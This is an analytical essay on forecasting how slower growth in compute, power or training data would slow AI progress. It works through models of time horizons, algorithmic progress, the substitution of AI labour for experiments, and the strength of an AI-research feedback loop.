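E is the compute that a developer spends on experiments. The exponent λ sets how much faster algorithms improve when experiments get more compute, and β sets how much harder further improvements become as algorithms get better. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If experiments expand quickly, algorithmic progress speeds up, but the better algorithms then leave harder problems and slow it down again. It settles at the rate where the two effects balance:

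growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Growth here means the growth rate of the logarithm. If training and experiments take constant shares of R&D compute, R, they both grow at the same rate as R, and the two equations combine into one:

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R

The elasticity γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by one percent and algorithms stay the same. If γ and λ/β are constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

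With the paper's values of 0.454 for γ and 0.95 for λ/β, a developer that triples its R&D compute every year improves its algorithms 2.8-fold a year. Its effective compute then grows 8.5-fold a year and its time horizon 2.6-fold. If R&D compute grew at half that exponential rate, or 1.7-fold a year, algorithms would also improve 1.7-fold and the horizon would grow only 1.6-fold. The horizon's doubling time would lengthen from about 9 months to about 17.

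The argument that γ is constant starts with past growth rates. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons and OpenAI's R&D compute both grew at steady and nearly equal exponential rates. Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed the compute figures from the company's tax filings and Epoch AI's data. If both growth rates were constant, the combined equation implies that γ was constant too.

This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because any two quantities that grow steadily have a constant ratio of growth rates. The number of AI researchers or the amount of investment might have fitted as well as compute. The historical data are compatible with the model, but the claim that slower compute growth would cause slower horizon growth depends on the model's equations. The second equation is the most doubtful. It treats experiment compute as the only input to algorithmic progress, which rules out a software-only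 singularity, in which AI systems improve their own methods faster and faster on a fixed amount of hardware.

### The test on two model families

One of the model's predictions doesn't depend on history. Among AI models trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope for every family. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which each come in several sizes. They measured the Llama horizons directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen horizons from scores on other benchmarks.

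This gave 30 data points across about four orders of magnitude of training compute. Each combination of family and benchmark had its own starting level, but all shared a single slope. That slope explained most of the remaining variation, with an R² of 0.906 (1 would be a perfect fit). The trend levelled off somewhat for the largest models.

One possible reason for the levelling off is that Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same body of text. The largest model therefore had too little text for its size to make the best use of its compute. To correct for this, the researchers used a published formula for how a model's error depends on its size and data. They replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have achieved the same error. The R² rose to 0.949, but a slight bend remained.

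Results from two model families make a roughly constant γ plausible, but they don't show that it will hold for models trained with thousands of times more compute. Other theories also predict a constant γ. The comparison doesn't test the second equation, because models with identical algorithms can't show how experiments improve algorithms. It also doesn't include reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through long chains of steps and which have led the frontier since late 2024.

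Combining γ with the growth of horizons and training compute across METR's models also gives an estimate of algorithmic progress, about 3.5-fold a year. This agrees with an earlier estimate made by other means, but the 95% interval runs from 1.9-fold to 37-fold, so many other estimates would have agreed with it too.

### The forecast under OpenAI's 2025 spending plan

To project OpenAI's compute, the researchers used the company's own spending forecast to 2030, which Efrati and Muppidi reported in September 2025 in *OpenAI's $350 Billion Computing Cost Problem*. They assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate and that compute growth after 2030 would stay at the rate planned for 2029–2030. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute follows its past trend until about 2028, then grows more slowly.

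| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks at 80% reliability | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after 2028. On the old trend, with a doubling every seven months, AI systems reach one-month tasks about 14 months after one-week tasks. Raising the reliability from 50% to 80% takes about another 16 months, because the tasks that AI systems can complete with 80% reliability are roughly five times shorter. Together, these steps take about 30 months on the old trend, and they add five years to the delay. Each year of progress on the old trend is therefore delayed by about two years and takes about three years on the slowed path, which is a slowdown factor of about a third.

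In this severe scenario, compute grows at a third of its old speed, or about 1.5-fold a year, which is hardly faster than computing per dollar improves. OpenAI's research budget would therefore have almost stopped growing.

Diminishing returns would make the delays longer. The researchers refitted the Llama and Qwen data with a curve that lets γ fall as compute rises, and the R² increased to 0.972. The better fit alone is weak evidence of diminishing returns, because adding a parameter never makes a fit worse. With this curve, the forecast delay in reaching one-week tasks at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven.

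Diminishing returns lengthen the delay because each milestone takes more compute. If a milestone needs ten times the compute available when the slowdown starts, a developer reaches it in 2.1 years when compute grows threefold a year and in 5.7 years when it grows 1.5-fold, a delay of 3.6 years. If diminishing returns raise the requirement to 30 times, the developer needs 3.1 years at the faster rate and 8.4 at the slower one, so the same slowdown in compute growth causes a delay of 5.3 years.

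Returns could also increase. METR (2026) pointed out that an AI able to do anything a person can would have an infinite time horizon, so horizons should eventually grow faster than exponentially. If they do, γ rises with compute and the forecast delays are too long. Whitfill and colleagues treat their main forecast as a lower bound on the delay if returns diminish and an upper bound if they increase. The Llama and Qwen data are slight evidence of diminishing returns, but those models have short horizons, and METR's argument applies mainly to long ones.

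### OpenAI's larger plans

OpenAI's spending plans have roughly doubled since the forecast. In September 2025 the company expected to spend about $350 billion on rented servers by 2030, plus $100 billion on reserve capacity, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI plans $100 billion in extra spending on reserve servers*. By February 2026 its target for spending on computing was about $600 billion, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI expects $600 bn in compute spending through 2030 ahead of IPO* (2026). The figure in a July presentation to investors was $856 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

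The model's slowdown factor depends on growth rates, so a larger total doesn't necessarily make the slowdown milder. Doubling OpenAI's research budget in every year would leave its growth after 2028 unchanged, but it would give a one-off gain equal to about seven months of progress on the old trend. At a third of that speed, the same progress takes about 1.7 years, so the four-year delay to one-month tasks would shrink to a little over two years. The new plans could not shorten the delay by more than this even if research got its full share of the increase, and much of the money may go to serving customers instead.

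The yearly figures for research suggest that the slowdown could be even sharper. Instapundit's blog post *HEY, BIG SPENDER* quotes a press account in which OpenAI expects its research computing to cost just over $25 billion in 2026, $121 billion in 2028, slightly more in 2029, and less than $100 billion in 2030 (the post has "million", evidently a slip). These figures are second-hand, but if 2027 comes to about $70 billion, they fit The Decoder's account of the company's revised projections, which gives a total of nearly $440 billion for training by the end of the decade. Research compute, measured in FLOP, would then grow about threefold a year until 2028. In 2030 it would grow at most 1.15-fold, since better hardware would only just outweigh the smaller budget. Extending the 2030 rate indefinitely, as the forecast does with the 2025 plan, would give a slowdown factor of about 0.1.

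A budget for 2030 is too uncertain to rely on so heavily. OpenAI has changed its plans several times in a year, and it may not spend what it plans. An analyst at Bernstein, an investment research firm, added up OpenAI's disclosed computing contracts and got $614 billion by 2030, according to *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* (杨, 2026). Annual spending would still be rising then, to a peak of $184 billion in 2031. The $614 billion covers both research and serving customers, and delays or cancellations could reduce it.

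The scenario is out of date, more because of faster AI progress than because of the new budgets. The forecast's baseline has AI systems reaching one-week tasks in late 2027 at the earliest. According to press accounts of METR's November 2026 measurements, the leading models can already do tasks that take people about a working week. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, models will reach one-month tasks in mid-2027 at 50% reliability and in spring 2028 at 80%. A slowdown that starts in 2028 would then barely delay either milestone, and would mainly affect tasks that take people many months or years.

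### Adding human researchers

Developers also employ people, and a power shortage wouldn't stop them from hiring. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues replace E in the second equation with a mix of experiment compute and human labour, E^(1−α) × L^α. The combined equation becomes

growth of Y = γ × [(1 + (λ/β)(1 − α)) × growth of R + (λ/β)α × growth of L]

They set α to 0.67, so labour counts for two thirds of the mix, and assume OpenAI's staff grows by a factor of 1.6 each year. With these inputs, they calculate that halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

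The appendix's inputs give a slightly smaller cut. Compute growth has a weight of 1 + 0.95 × 0.33 = 1.31, and staff growth has a weight of 0.95 × 0.67 = 0.64. If compute grows threefold a year, compute contributes 1.31 × ln 3 = 1.44 and staff contribute 0.64 × ln 1.6 = 0.30, for a total of 1.74. Halving compute growth leaves 0.72 + 0.30 = 1.02, which is 41% less. γ multiplies every term, so it cancels out. The cut is 44% if compute grows fivefold a year, and reaches 45% only if compute grows nearly eightfold. The difference doesn't affect the appendix's conclusion that hiring offsets little of a compute slowdown.

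The labour version explains past progress less well. If R&D compute grew about 3.4-fold a year, as horizons did, these inputs imply that horizons should have grown only 2.4-fold a year. Either γ is higher than the two model families suggest, or something else contributed to progress.

Staff growth might also slow, since the same investors pay for both staff and compute. The cut would then return to the full 50%. But AI systems could add far more research labour than hiring does, and how much that would help depends on how well labour can replace experiments.

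### If power stopped growing

A freeze in power would slow the growth of OpenAI's compute from threefold to about 1.4-fold a year, which is 0.31 times the original growth rate on a log scale. In the basic model, growth in the time horizon would slow by the same factor. A doubling time of four months would become 13 months, and going from one-week to one-month tasks would take 27 months instead of eight.

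The basic model describes the rate at which growth eventually settles, and under a freeze, growth would take years to reach that rate. Algorithmic progress depends on the level of experiment compute, which would still be high when the freeze began and would then rise a little. Whitfill and colleagues leave out this adjustment period because it lasts only months while compute is growing fast. They expect it to stay fairly short in a slowdown, but the speed of adjustment is proportional to λ times the growth rate of experiment compute, so adjustment takes much longer when experiment compute grows only 1.4-fold a year.

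With λ set to 1 for illustration, algorithms would still be improving at 61% of their old rate after one year of frozen power and at 47% after two. The growth rate of training compute would drop immediately. Combining the two effects gives a slowdown factor for the horizon of 0.64 when the freeze starts, 0.45 after a year and 0.39 after two, eventually falling to 0.31.

A developer could also protect its training runs by giving them compute that would otherwise go to experiments. The basic model doesn't allow for this because it holds the shares of training and experiments constant. In the version with diminishing returns, the researchers assume that training takes about a tenth of R&D compute. Starting from that share, a developer could keep tripling its training compute each year for two years while total R&D compute grew only 1.4-fold a year. With the settled rate for algorithms, the factor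 would be 0.60 in the first year and 0.50 in the second. In the third year, training would use almost all the compute and experiments would nearly stop.

| Case under frozen power | Slowdown factor | Doubling time, if four months before |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model, settled rate | 0.31 | 13 months |
| Basic model, after one year | 0.45 | 9 months |
| Staff still growing 1.6-fold a year, settled rate | 0.43 | 9 months |
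| Training protected, first year | 0.60 | 7 months |

So even if the basic model is right, its factor of 0.31 is too low for the first years of a shortage. If a freeze begins in 2027, a forecast to 2028 should use a factor closer to 0.5.

### Whether compute growth sped up after 2024

In this model, horizon growth changes only when compute growth does, but recent history looks like a counterexample. On METR's figures, horizons have grown about 1.6 times as fast since 2023 as they did from 2019 to early 2025, and 2.3 times as fast since 2024. If R&D compute was tripling every year before, it would have had to grow nearly sixfold a year to explain the first figure and thirteenfold a year to explain the second.

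Compute doesn't seem to have grown nearly that fast. OpenAI's computing power roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025, according to figures from its finance chief reported by Tom's Hardware. Better chips would raise the yearly growth in FLOP to somewhat more than fourfold, still with no sign of a jump. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts growth in training compute for frontier language models at fivefold a year. METR's assessment found that faster growth in training compute did not cause the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

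None of this measures R&D compute directly. OpenAI's figures include the power used to serve customers, and a developer could have moved compute into experiments while its total grew steadily. But a shift large enough to explain thirteenfold growth would soon have used up all the available compute. A proper test needs the kind of data in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which estimates how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and inference.

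The size of the acceleration is also uncertain. Epoch AI dates a 40% acceleration in METR's horizons to October 2024 and a 90% acceleration in its own capabilities index to April 2024. Epoch AI later found that a separate trend for reasoning models best fit three of four measures, with a one-off jump followed by growth two to three times as fast as for other models. The fourth measure, based on a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

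Reinforcement learning could explain why capability growth sped up when compute growth did not. Ord points out in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that developers had been using so little compute for it that they could increase that amount 10- or 100-fold before doubling the total compute used to train a model. In an analysis of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, Epoch AI likewise attributes the model's gains over GPT-4o to a new training method and not to much more training compute. In the forecasting model's terms, A jumped for a reason other than growth in E.

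A boost of this kind fades as reinforcement learning fills the training budget. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimates that developers must use 10,000 times more compute for reinforcement learning to get the gain they would get from using 100 times more compute when running the model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) responds that this estimate relies on a few points read from charts with unlabelled axes, and that better training methods have probably improved the returns since then. The objection is fair, but it only changes how long the boost lasts.

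The other candidate is compute at the time of use, since reasoning models write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Ord compared Anthropic's reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the model he takes to be its base. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the reasoning model scored 34 percentage points higher. He attributes 28 of these points to chains of reasoning up to 30 times as long, and the other 6 to better answers at the same length. Longer reasoning accounted for 63% of the gain on a science test and 92% on a mathematics competition. If the same holds for software tasks, time horizons depend on a third quantity that the forecasting model leaves out. A power shortage would restrict this quantity too, because a model that uses 30 times as much compute per answer can give only a thirtieth as many answers on the same power.

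These results come from one pair of models on short questions with known answers, and there are reasons to doubt that longer reasoning explains years of faster growth on METR's tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that an AI naturally uses more compute on a task that takes a person longer. A rise in the AI's cost relative to a person's for the same work would be unsustainable, however, and the essay's author suspects that this drove only a few of the gains of 2025. The essay's data are invented for illustration, but a commenter suggests checking whether the cost of running the models doubles faster than the horizon. The cost of a given capability is also falling 5- to 10-fold a year, by Epoch AI's rough estimate. Between April and December 2025, for example, the cost of solving about 27% of the problems on a difficult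 mathematics benchmark fell threefold.

Longer reasoning therefore probably explains part of the jump when reasoning models appeared, and reinforcement learning probably explains more of the faster growth since then. Developers introduced both over the same few months, so outside data can't separate their effects cleanly. Either way, the forecast assumes a constant ratio of horizon growth to compute growth, and that ratio changed.

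How much this changes the slowdown factor depends on whether the extra growth needs more compute to continue. With METR's trend since 2023 as the baseline, the older trend accounts for 63% of the speed. If frozen power slows that part to 0.31 of its usual speed and the other 37% continues unaffected, the factor is 0.63 × 0.31 + 0.37 = 0.56. With the trend since 2024 as the baseline, it would be 0.70. Both values are optimistic, because reinforcement learning and long reasoning use a lot of compute, so a shortage would hold them back too. If the extra growth is going to fade anyway, it should be left out of both the baseline and the slowed path, and the factor returns to 0.31, measured against a slower baseline.

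## How much algorithmic progress depends on compute

The proportional model assumes that algorithmic progress slows as much as compute growth does. To see how much this matters, take a developer whose compute grows fourfold a year and whose algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and let a power limit cut compute growth to 1.4-fold. If the algorithms keep improving at their old pace, the slowdown factor is

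s = (ln 1.4 + ln 3) / (ln 4 + ln 3) = 0.58

If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth, the factor is ln 1.4 / ln 4 = 0.24. A four-month doubling time would then lengthen to more than 16 months, compared with 7 months in the first case. Once a forecaster has chosen a baseline, the assumption about algorithmic progress changes the factor more than any other. Varying chip efficiency across the range of estimates, for example, moved it only from 0.23 to 0.35.

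The truth probably lies somewhere in between. Write c for the logarithm of annual compute growth on the baseline, c′ for the same quantity under the limit, a for the logarithm of annual algorithmic progress, and d for the share of that progress that rises and falls with compute growth. Then

s = [c′ + a(1 − d + d × c′/c)] / (c + a)

With d at one half, the factor in this example is 0.41. In an informal forum comment, one commenter guesses that about half of algorithmic progress depends on growing hardware, and concludes that stopping hardware growth would cut AI progress to a quarter of its speed. The formula gives the same answer if compute and algorithms contribute equally to progress. Forethought, a research institute that studies the effects of advanced AI, also assumes this equal split in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

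### How fast algorithms improve

The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They compared hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell 2.8-fold a year. Newer estimates are mostly higher. In a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho lists Epoch's December 2025 estimate of sixfold a year and one by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Scher's median is 16-fold and his overall guess is 20-fold. Ho's own best guess is tenfold, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold.

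| Estimate | Algorithmic progress per year | Factor if it doesn't depend on compute |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3-fold | 0.58 |
| Epoch AI, December 2025 | 6-fold | 0.67 |
| Ho's best guess | 10-fold | 0.72 |
| Scher, median | 16-fold | 0.75 |
| Scher, overall guess | 20-fold | 0.76 |

If algorithmic progress depends fully on compute, the factor is 0.24 in every row. How much it depends on compute therefore matters more when the rate is faster.

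Part of the spread in estimates comes from the methods. One approach picks a level of capability and tracks how little compute successive models needed to reach it. Few models are at any one level, so a single pair can dominate the result. For example, GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute, which would imply a 240-million-fold improvement a year. The other approach fits one equation to all models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues did this, assuming that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimated rate as much as nine times too fast. Methods can also give different results on the same data. Epoch's December 2025 study got sixfold from its main method, tenfold from direct comparisons between models and 20-fold from a simple regression.

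The estimates also cover different stages of training. The 2024 figure covers only pre-training, when a model first learns to predict text. Later estimates include some gains from the stages that follow. Ho thinks better training data explains much of the progress, including data that larger models produce for smaller ones. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the compute, by the usual accounting, which leaves out the compute used for the larger model.

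Gains of this kind help a developer catch up with an existing model, but they don't by themselves help the leading developer build a better model with the same compute. The highest rates therefore probably overstate how fast a leading developer could progress during a power shortage, although some studies that tried to exclude such models still found fast progress. A range of 3- to 10-fold a year is more reasonable for forecasts about leading models.

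### Compute for experiments

Researchers find better algorithms by thinking of new methods and testing them. Research effort is the combined input of labour and experiments to this work. In the AI Futures Model, a simulation of how AI might come to automate its own research, ten times as much experiment compute gives about 2.5 times as much research effort. This is an elasticity of 0.4, since 10^0.4 is about 2.5. The model's developers based this estimate on interviews and surveys.

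Algorithmic progress still depends on compute when the elasticity is low. If experiment compute were the only input that grew, as in the basic proportional model, cutting its growth to a quarter would eventually cut algorithmic progress to a quarter, whether the elasticity was 0.4 or 0.9. The slowdown is milder only to the extent that other inputs, mainly staff, keep growing.

In an informal forum calculation, the AI Futures developers assume that a hundredfold increase in research labour would triple research effort, an elasticity of 0.24, and that labour currently doubles each year. If compute grows fourfold a year, it adds 0.40 × ln 4 = 0.55 to the logarithm of research effort each year, and labour adds 0.24 × ln 2 = 0.17. If compute growth falls to 1.4-fold a year, compute adds only 0.13, so research effort grows at 42% of its old rate. Algorithmic progress would eventually slow in the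 same proportion, from threefold to 1.6-fold a year, and the factor would be 0.32.

Developers' spending provides a second estimate. A company that minimises its costs divides its spending so that an extra dollar would add the same output whichever input it bought. Under standard assumptions, each input's elasticity then equals its share of spending, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries were about a third of the cost of training models. If compute made up the rest, its elasticity would be 0.67 and the factor would be 0.31, almost the same as the survey-based value. Both methods are rough, but both suggest that experiments drive most of the growth in research effort.

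*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a similar elasticity to model an international pause in AI development, but gets a much milder slowdown. Gan assumes an elasticity of one half without estimating it, so quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of progress at a given level of capability. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Better AI makes research ten times as productive over this period. At full speed, compute doubles every six months and the period lasts 18 months. If compute growth fell to 1.4-fold a year at the start, Gan's equation would give about 26 months, an average pace 0.69 times full speed. With no growth in compute, it would give about 32 months, or 0.57 times full speed.

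The elasticities of 0.4 and 0.5 are too close to explain the difference between factors of 0.32 and 0.69. Gan's equation has no term that makes improvements harder to find over time, so research on a fixed amount of compute never slows down. Gan also considers a short period, in which the developer loses only about two years of compute growth, whereas 0.32 is the factor after a long adjustment. To get a slowdown factor from an elasticity, a forecaster must also assume how quickly ideas get harder to find and how long the limit lasts.

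All these figures rest on thin evidence. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue that the data and assumptions behind such estimates are shakier than most people realise. For example, estimates that count only one company's staff and compute miss the outside research the company builds on. The best evidence would come from trials inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, perhaps using AI agents as the labour to reduce the cost. A cheaper alternative is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If doubling either alone would help little but doubling both would help a lot, each input limits how much the other can contribute.

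### Improvements that need scale

Slower growth in experiments would take years to have its full effect, but the size of training runs can affect algorithmic progress immediately. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that some methods save far more compute in large runs than in small ones. They measured each method by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute the old method needs to reach the same performance.

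They began with small transformers, the design behind today's language models, and removed modern improvements one at a time. Most of the improvements gave less than a twofold gain. Combined with the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, the improvements gave a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Both figures are far below the 22,000-fold gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023.

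Scale explains much of the gap. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes, the transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as they raised the performance both had to match. Extrapolating to the training compute of 2023, they attribute a 352-fold gain to the transformer. They attribute another 3.7-fold gain to a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training text, which also matters more at larger scale. The remaining changes contribute a 2.6-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the combined gain.

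Some new methods, once developers adopt them, gain a growing advantage over old ones as training runs get bigger, even if nobody discovers anything new. Standard estimates count this growth as algorithmic progress, but the growth stops if runs stop getting bigger.

Setting d to 0.88 would still be a mistake, because the transformer would have been a large improvement even without any growth in compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which uses somewhat larger estimates of the efficiency gains, estimates that efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 along the actual path of compute, but would have risen only 155-fold if training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Measured in logarithms, about half the progress therefore depended on growing compute, which corresponds to a factor of 0.41. If slower growth in experiments also held back the other half as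 much as the AI Futures elasticities imply, the factor would eventually fall to 0.28.

Even the 155-fold gain came almost entirely from the transformer, and a developer with fixed compute would need another discovery of similar size to repeat it. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of increasingly large transformers that use only part of the network for each piece of text. The efficiency of these models improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers, so there is no progress by that second measure. A forecaster who assumes that algorithms would keep improving threefold a year on frozen compute may be counting gains over methods that developers abandoned years ago.

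The experiments behind these results were small. Ho points out that the study extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude of compute and does not test better data or later stages of training. Leading models also improved over the year before his review without much growth in training compute, and better data explains this more easily than scale does. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attributed only about a fifth of the total gains to the transformer and saw no clear slowdown after it was introduced. But Forethought cites later work in which the advantage of using only part of the network also grows with scale, and suspects that the same is true of reinforcement learning. Progress would then depend more on compute than Gundlach and colleagues estimate.

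Developers who couldn't scale up might also look for methods that work well at the scale they have. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the field may have found methods suited to large runs because it expected runs to keep growing. Forethought adds that larger runs make new kinds of improvement possible, so a freeze at today's scale could leave more to discover than a freeze in 2017 would have. Past gains at a fixed scale are therefore an uncertain guide to progress under a freeze, but they are the only direct evidence against assuming that algorithmic progress would continue at full speed.

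### Whether AI labour can replace experiments

During a power shortage, a developer could use AI systems to choose experiments more carefully, catch errors before running them and stop unpromising ones early. How much this would help depends on how easily labour can replace compute. Economists often describe this with a constant-elasticity production function:

R = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

R is research effort, K is experiment compute, L is labour, and α sets the weight of compute. The parameter ρ measures how easily one input replaces the other. If ρ is above zero, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If ρ is zero, each input has a constant elasticity. If ρ is below zero, the term L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so research effort cannot rise above α^(1/ρ) × K.

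Epoch AI has argued that this ceiling could be low. It cites an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. With equal weights on both inputs, even unlimited labour would make research only about six times as fast as today. Tom Davidson replies in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research. In studies of manufacturing, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies only about twofold, whereas automated research could multiply labour by many orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not the effect of making them smarter or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that research would be six times as fast if every employee were as good as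 the best one.

Davidson's other main objection is that researchers need experiments rather than compute itself. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a developer can run twice as many experiments of a given quality on the same chips, as Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* also argues. A sceptic could answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter. Davidson responds that the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade without slowing algorithmic progress. He concludes that ρ probably lies between −0.2 and 0. In the comments, a forum user added that the ratio of labour to compute has already changed by orders of magnitude without either input becoming a hard bottleneck. Davidson agreed that this is evidence against the simple version of Epoch's case, but weaker evidence against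 a version based on large experiments.

AI researchers' guesses fall between the two positions. Those interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* thought abundant AI labour might speed up progress 2- to 20-fold, with experiments as the main constraint. The AI Futures Model caps the gain from coding labour alone at 15-fold, but its developers' 90% interval for the cap runs from 2- to about 200-fold.

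Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure directly how easily compute and labour can replace each other at AI companies, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to labour over this period, and companies should shift further towards compute if it can easily replace labour. The shift implied an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, or a ρ of about 0.6, which means that the two replace each other easily. When Whitfill and Wu assumed that only experiments near the size of the largest training runs matter, the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that neither input can replace the other.

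Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no data on experiments, so they assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute. Once they control for training compute, all that is left to explain is how headcounts moved with prices. They acknowledge that their second estimate could be badly wrong if that ratio of research to training compute changed over time.

The table below shows what each view implies for the slowdown factor if labour and compute have equal weight today and labour then grows 100-fold relative to compute. The calculation also assumes that labour keeps growing tenfold a year (a rate invented for illustration), that compute growth falls from fourfold to 1.4-fold a year, and that algorithms would improve threefold a year without the compute slowdown.

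| View | ρ | Ceiling on research speed | Elasticity to compute after labour grows 100-fold | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's comparison with manufacturing | −0.4 | 6 times today's | 0.86 | 0.31 |
| Davidson's lower value | −0.2 | 32 times today's | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Davidson's upper value | 0 | None | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Whitfill and Wu, first estimate | 0.6 | None | 0.06 | 0.57 |

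When ρ is negative, abundant AI labour speeds up research but also makes it more dependent on compute. A developer with millions of AI researchers and too few chips would gain little from adding researchers and a lot from adding chips. Its research could be faster than today's and still be less than half as fast as it would be without a power limit.

In Whitfill and Wu's second version, the useful input is the number of experiments near the size of the largest training run. A power limit that slows research and training compute equally leaves that number unchanged, because the experiments and the largest run both stay smaller than on the baseline. Taken literally, this version implies that algorithms would improve at their old pace and the factor would be 0.58, even though labour cannot replace experiments at all. That holds only if the improvements don't themselves need larger runs, which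 the work of Gundlach and colleagues gives reason to doubt.

### The strength of the feedback loop

The table's rate of labour growth might be hard to sustain, because AI systems that do research also need chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding assistance had grown 100-fold in six months. During a power shortage, AI coding assistants would compete with experiments for electricity. If AI did all the research labour, a developer could increase that labour only with more compute or better algorithms.

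Better algorithms could in principle be enough. They make AI systems better researchers, and those systems then find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the strength of this loop by multiplying three quantities:

return to research × gain in research effort per point of AI capability × points of capability per unit of algorithmic efficiency

If the product is above one, progress accelerates even on fixed compute. They set the first quantity at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. They set the third at 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of efficiency. With these values, the loop sustains itself if one more point of capability raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

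The actual gain seems to be smaller. Anthropic's staff reported that a recent Claude model made them about four times as productive, and the index had risen 16 points since coding agents appeared in early 2025, which works out to a gain of about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, but they also expect the gain per point to be increasing.

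This conclusion depends on how fast algorithms improve. If they improve sixfold a year and research inputs still grow threefold, the return to research is 1.6 and the threshold falls to about 9%, roughly the reported gain. At Ho's best guess of tenfold, the threshold is 7% and the loop would already sustain itself. But if much of the measured progress comes from larger training runs, the return to research is lower and the threshold rises again. The available data are consistent with either case.

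A loop below the threshold amplifies the effect of every other input, so it speeds up algorithmic progress by the same proportion with or without a power limit and leaves the slowdown factor unchanged. If AI did all the research labour, every input would ultimately depend on compute, and the factor would eventually fall to 0.24. Above the threshold, algorithmic progress would keep accelerating even with fixed compute. A power limit would then delay progress, but the slowdown factor would not settle at a fixed value.

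Current evidence suggests that the feedback loop from AI agents' research to better AI is weak for now. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR test in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors' gains, at roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% of extra speed, diminished much more slowly. The agents' results suggest that a developer facing a power shortage today could not keep algorithms improving at full speed just by running more agents, but they come from a single run on one task and don't show how later systems would perform.

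## What running out of training data would do

A data shortage, unlike a power shortage, would not limit the growth of compute. Developers could still add chips, train larger models and run more experiments, but each extra unit of compute would improve a model less, because the model would have little new text to learn from. The slowdown factor therefore starts close to one and falls as the gap between compute and data widens.

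### How much text there is

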